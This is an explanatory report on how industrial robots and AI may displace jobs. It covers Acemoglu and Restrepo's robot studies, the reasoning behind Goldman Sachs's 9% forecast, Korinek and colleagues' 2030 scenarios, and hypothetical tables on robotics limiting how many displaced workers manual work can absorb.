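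Waymo's history suggests that the early years are the slowest. It began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the public in one metropolitan area. It took about five more years to reach five areas, and then added ten in 16 months. Robots with hands could follow a similar course, with years of trials in a few warehouses and then a rapid spread to sites much like them. Repair and construction would probably come much later, because their sites vary more than streets do from city to city.

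## From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Robots can take over a share of work without employment falling by the same share. Estimates for earlier industrial robots include a loss of about three jobs per robot in the US, no overall loss in Germany, and a gain in Japan. Goldman Sachs expects up to 9% of US workers to lose their current jobs during the transition to AI. Robots could raise that figure and also take over many of the manual jobs that displaced office workers might otherwise move into.

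### Three forces

Automation takes work away from people, which economists call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on other things, and some of the extra work goes to people. This is the productivity effect. Companies also create new tasks for people, such as maintaining the machines.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers and robots take over 30% of the work on each parcel. The same number of parcels would then need 70 people. If lower prices bring in 20% more parcels, the warehouse needs 84 people, and if it also hires six technicians, it has 90 jobs:

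jobs after = 100 × (1 − 0.30) × 1.20 + 6 = 90

Without the technicians, the number of parcels would have to rise by 43% to keep all 100 people employed.

Demand has sometimes grown by far more than that. The economist James Bessen estimates that during the 19th century, machines replaced 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of weavers still grew, because people bought much more cloth once it was cheap.

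Displacement becomes more severe as automation advances. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, calculate its effect on an industry's employment, before any change in output, as:

fall in employment = increase in the share of tasks robots do / share of tasks people still do

When robots go from doing 20% of an industry's tasks to doing 21%, they remove 1/80, or 1.25%, of the remaining jobs, compared with 1/20, or 5%, when they go from 80% to 81%.

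New tasks have been an important source of jobs, but a less reliable one in recent decades. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but were only about half as many between 1987 and 2017.

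### What earlier robots did to employment

The best-known US evidence comes from comparing local labor markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how exposed each area was from the industries it had before robots spread:

area's exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in robots per worker in that industry)

The researchers used data on robot growth in European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. If they had used US data, a problem specific to American carmakers might have changed both their robot purchases and their hiring, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the robots on hiring from the effect of that problem.

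The US stock of robots grew by about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in the average area, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. This amounts to about six local jobs lost per robot. Some of these jobs were in shops and construction, because factory workers had less to spend.

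The rest of the country gained from cheaper goods, so the national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points, 0.42% of wages and 3.3 jobs per robot. These depend on a model of how areas trade with each other, because comparing areas shows only how they did relative to each other. In an earlier summary on the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national loss at 0.34 percentage points when they allowed only for trade, and at about 0.18 when they also included effects on local services.

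The local result is more secure, because areas that later received many robots had no unusual trends in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990. The losses also remain when the researchers leave out the car industry, which has 38% of the robots, and they found no similar losses from computers or other machinery. Some other change could still have affected the same industries in Europe and the United States.

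Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reached a more favorable result in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compares industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour and raised wages. They found no clear effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

Later research outside the United States is also more favorable. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) studied German local labor markets between 1994 and 2014 and found that robots reduced factory jobs but new jobs in business services offset the loss. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in new occupations. Young people lost out because factories created fewer jobs for them. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that falling robot prices between 1978 and 2017 increased both the number of robots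 and employment.

Studies of individual companies can make robots look better for employment than they are. Michael Koch and colleagues (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%, while those that didn't lost jobs. A company that cuts costs can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so its hiring is a poor guide to employment in the industry as a whole.

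The same thing may happen between countries. Germany and Japan export many of the cars their robots help build, so some of the workers those robots displaced may have been abroad. The US estimate is the most relevant of these for American workers, but it covers factory machines with fixed routines and ends in 2007. Robots that drive taxis or stock shops would affect industries that sell mostly to local customers.

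### Fifty years of decline

Anthropic finds that pay and employment fell more in robot-exposed jobs over the past 50 years. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, but a correlation can't show that robots caused the declines. Over the same period, American manufacturers faced more competition from imports and moved production abroad, unions lost members, and employers began to pay more for college degrees. These changes hurt many of the same workers.

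There also seem to be too few robots to have caused most of the decline. If each of the roughly 400,000 industrial robots in US factories had eliminated 3.3 jobs, the total loss would be about 1.3 million jobs, or less than 1% of US employment. Manufacturing alone has lost nearly seven million jobs since 1979.

The timing of the losses would be better evidence. If welding jobs began to disappear soon after robots became able to weld, while similar jobs that robots couldn't yet do held steady, robots would be a likely cause. If both kinds of job declined together, trade or some other change would be a more likely cause.

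### How Goldman gets to 9%

Goldman bases its forecast of job losses on how much AI will raise productivity, separately from its estimate that AI could automate 25% of work hours. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs assumes a productivity gain of 15%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The forecast also uses a historical rate, reported in PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). For each 1% that technology added to productivity in the past, another 0.5 to 0.6% of jobs disappeared over the following two years.

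workers displaced = 15 × 0.6 = 9%

The lower ratio gives 7.5%. Goldman expects 9%, or about 15 million people, to lose their jobs over about ten years.

In June 2026 Goldman raised its forecast from 6–7% because it began looking at how many people leave their jobs instead of how many are unemployed. Both forecasts assume a 15% productivity gain from AI. Unemployment rises by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for each 1% gain in productivity, because some people who lose their jobs quickly find another and some stop looking. The new method is therefore better for measuring displacement.

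Goldman also expects companies to hire less. 赵 reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度* that each 1% gain in productivity lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points, so a 15% gain would lower it by about 3 points. People who never get a job because of this don't count as displaced, but they are worse off too.

If the 9% job losses Goldman estimates were spread evenly over ten years, they would affect 0.9% of workers a year. If most of those workers found work within a year, AI would add less than a percentage point to unemployment at any one time, so Goldman doesn't expect 9% unemployment. Goldman also points out that the US economy already creates 25 to 35 million jobs a year, while AI would displace about 1.5 million people a year.

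Briggs expects technology to create new jobs for many of the people who lose theirs, despite headlines such as The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). But this isn't certain. 卜, in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, reports that Goldman's own June study quoted Acemoglu's warning that no economic law makes new jobs appear as fast as old ones disappear. People who do find new jobs often earn less than before.

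The losses may also be concentrated in recessions. According to Lichtenberg, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If half of Goldman's 9% lost their jobs in a two-year recession, more than 2% of workers would be displaced each year, when few companies were hiring.

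### Adding robots to the forecast

Goldman's 15% is for generative AI. The table shows a hypothetical in which robots add to it and the historical ratio stays at 0.6.

| Extra productivity gain from robots | Workers displaced | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15 million |
| 2% | 10.2% | 17 million |
| 5% | 12% | 20 million |
| 10% | 15% | 25 million |

Estimates of job losses depend heavily on the assumed productivity gain. Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by only 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. At Goldman's ratio of job displacement to productivity gains, that would displace about 0.4% of workers, or some 700,000 people.

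The ratio might not hold for robots, because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person can displace many people without making the economy much more productive. Suppose robots take over 10% of all working hours and do the work 5% more cheaply. Pay makes up about 60% of national income, so the saving is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.05, or 0.3% of GDP. Multiplying that by the ratio of 0.6 gives 0.2% of workers displaced, even though robots now do 10% of the work.

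The result is very different if productivity means output per hour of human work. If people produce the same output in 90% of the hours, output per hour rises by about 11%, and the ratio gives almost 7%. Goldman used output per unit of labor for the whole economy, but for individual industries it used a measure that also counts machine costs. The two measures gave similar ratios for past technologies but may not for robots. Anthropic estimates that a packing robot is only about 7% cheaper than a packer, so the first robots to replace people might well save employers very little.

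Economists use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is only slightly better than the workers it replaces. It raises productivity too little to create many jobs elsewhere, so it can hurt workers more than technology that far outperforms them.

Goldman's evidence also comes mostly from office technology. 赵 lists 25 occupations that the bank selected because technology had severely affected them, including proofreaders, file clerks, bank tellers and a few manual occupations such as longshoremen. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of about 25% in five years, and by almost 60% among photo processors. Goldman treats these declines as close to the worst case for a single occupation. But most other work remained open to the people who lost these jobs, which might not be true if software and robots advanced together.

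The losses in these occupations came mainly from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and less from weaker hiring. The rate at which people left rose in 19 of the 25, by 3.8 percentage points on average. German factories instead adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Two countries that lose the same number of jobs can therefore have very different numbers of displaced workers.

### Manual work as a bottleneck

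As long as only software improves, physical work limits how much the economy can produce. An architect with AI might design ten houses in the time one used to take, but builders still have to put them up. Faster design makes builders more valuable, because each additional house now depends mainly on them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that different tasks mostly need each other. If office and physical work each start with half of total spending, then:

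growth in output = 1 / (0.5 / growth in office work + 0.5 / growth in physical work)

With ten times as much office work and the same amount of physical work, output grows 1.8-fold. Even unlimited office work could only double it. If robots also increase physical work tenfold, output grows tenfold. Robots could therefore make the economy much richer than software alone could, but they would remove the shortage that makes manual workers more valuable.

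Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and above one the bottleneck largely disappears. They use the lower value in a model of the US economy up to 2030, published by the Anthropic Institute. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62.4% of workers. The other 37.6% mostly do manual or personal service work. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

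| Start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
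| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. In the extreme one, manual and service workers gain a great deal while people in cognitive jobs lose, and not everyone who loses a job can move quickly to another occupation. For every 100 people in the labor force, cognitive occupations lose about 13 jobs by 2030, other occupations add about five, and about eight more people are unemployed.

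Changing occupation is hard even in normal times. Among unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work in the US in 2010–19, 19% took a job outside those occupations. The share was 28% for sales and office workers and 10% for managers and professionals. The extreme scenario assumes that switching becomes much harder because so many people are trying to do it at once.

Pay is another obstacle. In the model, people who switch occupations immediately earn the full wage of their new one. But Korinek and colleagues note that displaced workers usually take pay cuts of 10 to 20% when they find new jobs, and that those who change occupation tend to lose the most. A 45-year-old accountant who becomes an apprentice electrician won't earn an electrician's wage for years.

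There is already a small sign that manual work is offsetting some of the weaker hiring. In October 2026, Goldman found that job growth in the industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 below its long-run trend, and that extra hiring for AI-related construction roughly made up the difference, as 赵 reports. But the new jobs won't necessarily go to the people who lost work, since a laid-off copywriter in New York gains little from construction hiring in Texas.

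Office work has bottlenecks too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person rose, but even nontechnical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People's attention now limits what the agents can achieve, so some cognitive work may stay in demand for longer than the extreme scenario assumes. However, an AI company is hardly a typical employer, and junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before.

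### If robots advance as well

The model can also give a rough idea of what robots would change. Once people have had time to move, the share of workers in other occupations depends on how much work is left on each side:

share in other occupations = 0.376 × (1 − R) / [0.376 × (1 − R) + 0.624 × (1 − A)]

A is the share of labor that AI makes unnecessary in cognitive occupations, about 45% in the extreme scenario, and R is the share that robots make unnecessary in other occupations. The model does not include R, so every row below except the first is hypothetical. Those rows assume that robots create no new tasks and that wages adjust until everyone has a job.

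| Labor that robots make unnecessary in other occupations | Share of workers in those occupations | Growth in jobs there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 39% |
| 10% | 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 47% | 24% |
| 30% | 43% | 15% |
| 45% | 38% | None |

Without robots, manual and service occupations would eventually have 39% more jobs, enough for everyone whom AI displaces from cognitive work. If robots made 30% of the labor in those occupations unnecessary, they would add only 15% more jobs. At 45%, neither cognitive occupations nor manual and service occupations could absorb workers displaced from the other group, and workers from both would compete for the remaining jobs.

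A ten-point rise in exposure has a different effect in manual work than in office work, because it reduces the number of jobs that displaced office workers could move into. Total exposure doesn't capture this difference. If robots advanced but software did not, displaced drivers could in principle move into office jobs, though many would need more education.

Robots will probably come too late to keep the first laid-off office workers from finding jobs in other occupations. If robots become cost-competitive for 10% of all job tasks in 12 to 24 years, and nearly all of those tasks are in these other occupations, they could do about 27% of the work there. Jobs in those occupations would then grow by about 18% instead of 39%. This would happen around 2038 to 2050, well after the wave of office layoffs in the extreme scenario.

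A greater danger is that displaced workers would have to change occupations twice. The easiest jobs for a displaced office worker to enter, such as driving and warehouse work, are among the most exposed to robots, while safer jobs such as nursing take longer to learn. Someone who loses a clerical job in 2029 and becomes a delivery driver might lose the driving job a decade later.

Wages would depend partly on how easily the economy can build the machines. In the extreme scenario, average wages in 2030 are 30% higher than they would be without AI if investors can supply unlimited capital at the usual return, but 9% lower if capital is scarce. Robots could be closer to the scarce case at first because factories, motors and repair networks take years to build, though the same scarcity would limit how many people robots could replace.

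At the extreme, people might have few jobs to move to. Anthropic (2026) warns in its economic policy framework that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor." Even then, customers might want people for some work, though nobody knows how many jobs that would support. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek suggests that inputs such as "human touch" would be the bottleneck in an economy where machines do nearly everything else.

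### Labor shortages and new work

Analysts at Barclays, among others, argue that robots will mostly do jobs that employers can't find people to fill. Populations are aging, and Korinek and colleagues cite official projections that the US labor force will grow by only about 0.4% a year. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an industry group, projected that 1.9 million US manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2033.

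There is good evidence that labor shortages encourage companies to buy robots. In earlier research, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that faster population aging largely explained why some European countries were ahead of the United States in robotics. Aging may also help explain why robots did less harm to employment in Germany and Japan, since a robot that replaces a retiring worker doesn't put anyone out of a job.

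High turnover has a similar effect. In Korinek and colleagues' model, about 1.4% of workers outside cognitive occupations leave their jobs each month in normal times, or roughly 16% a year. An employer with average turnover could therefore eliminate a tenth of its positions in a year without dismissing anyone. People who would have filled those positions would have to look elsewhere, as young Germans did.

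The argument is weaker where low pay causes the shortage. A nursing home that can't find aides at $18 an hour might find them at $25. If it could buy a robot instead, the residents would still get care, but the aides would not get the raise. Robots can also do little to relieve shortages of nurses or repair technicians.

Software could shrink these shortages as well. If AI displaces many office workers, more people will look for manual and service jobs, and employers will have less trouble filling them. Robots would help most if office automation were slow and many people retired. In the extreme scenario, robots would compete with people who badly needed the work.

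Robots also create jobs for the people who install, program and maintain them. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot already accounts for these jobs, and robots that people can instruct in plain language would need less of this work. Cheaper goods and services could create more jobs than robot maintenance, especially if robots let people afford houses or home care they now go without.

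Acemoglu accepts that robots raise productivity and matter for growth. But he told MIT Sloan that workers will share in the gains only if automation comes with "other technological changes that create jobs." Whether AI will bring such changes is harder to predict than which tasks a robot can do, because most of the new jobs of the past century weren't named until people were already doing them.
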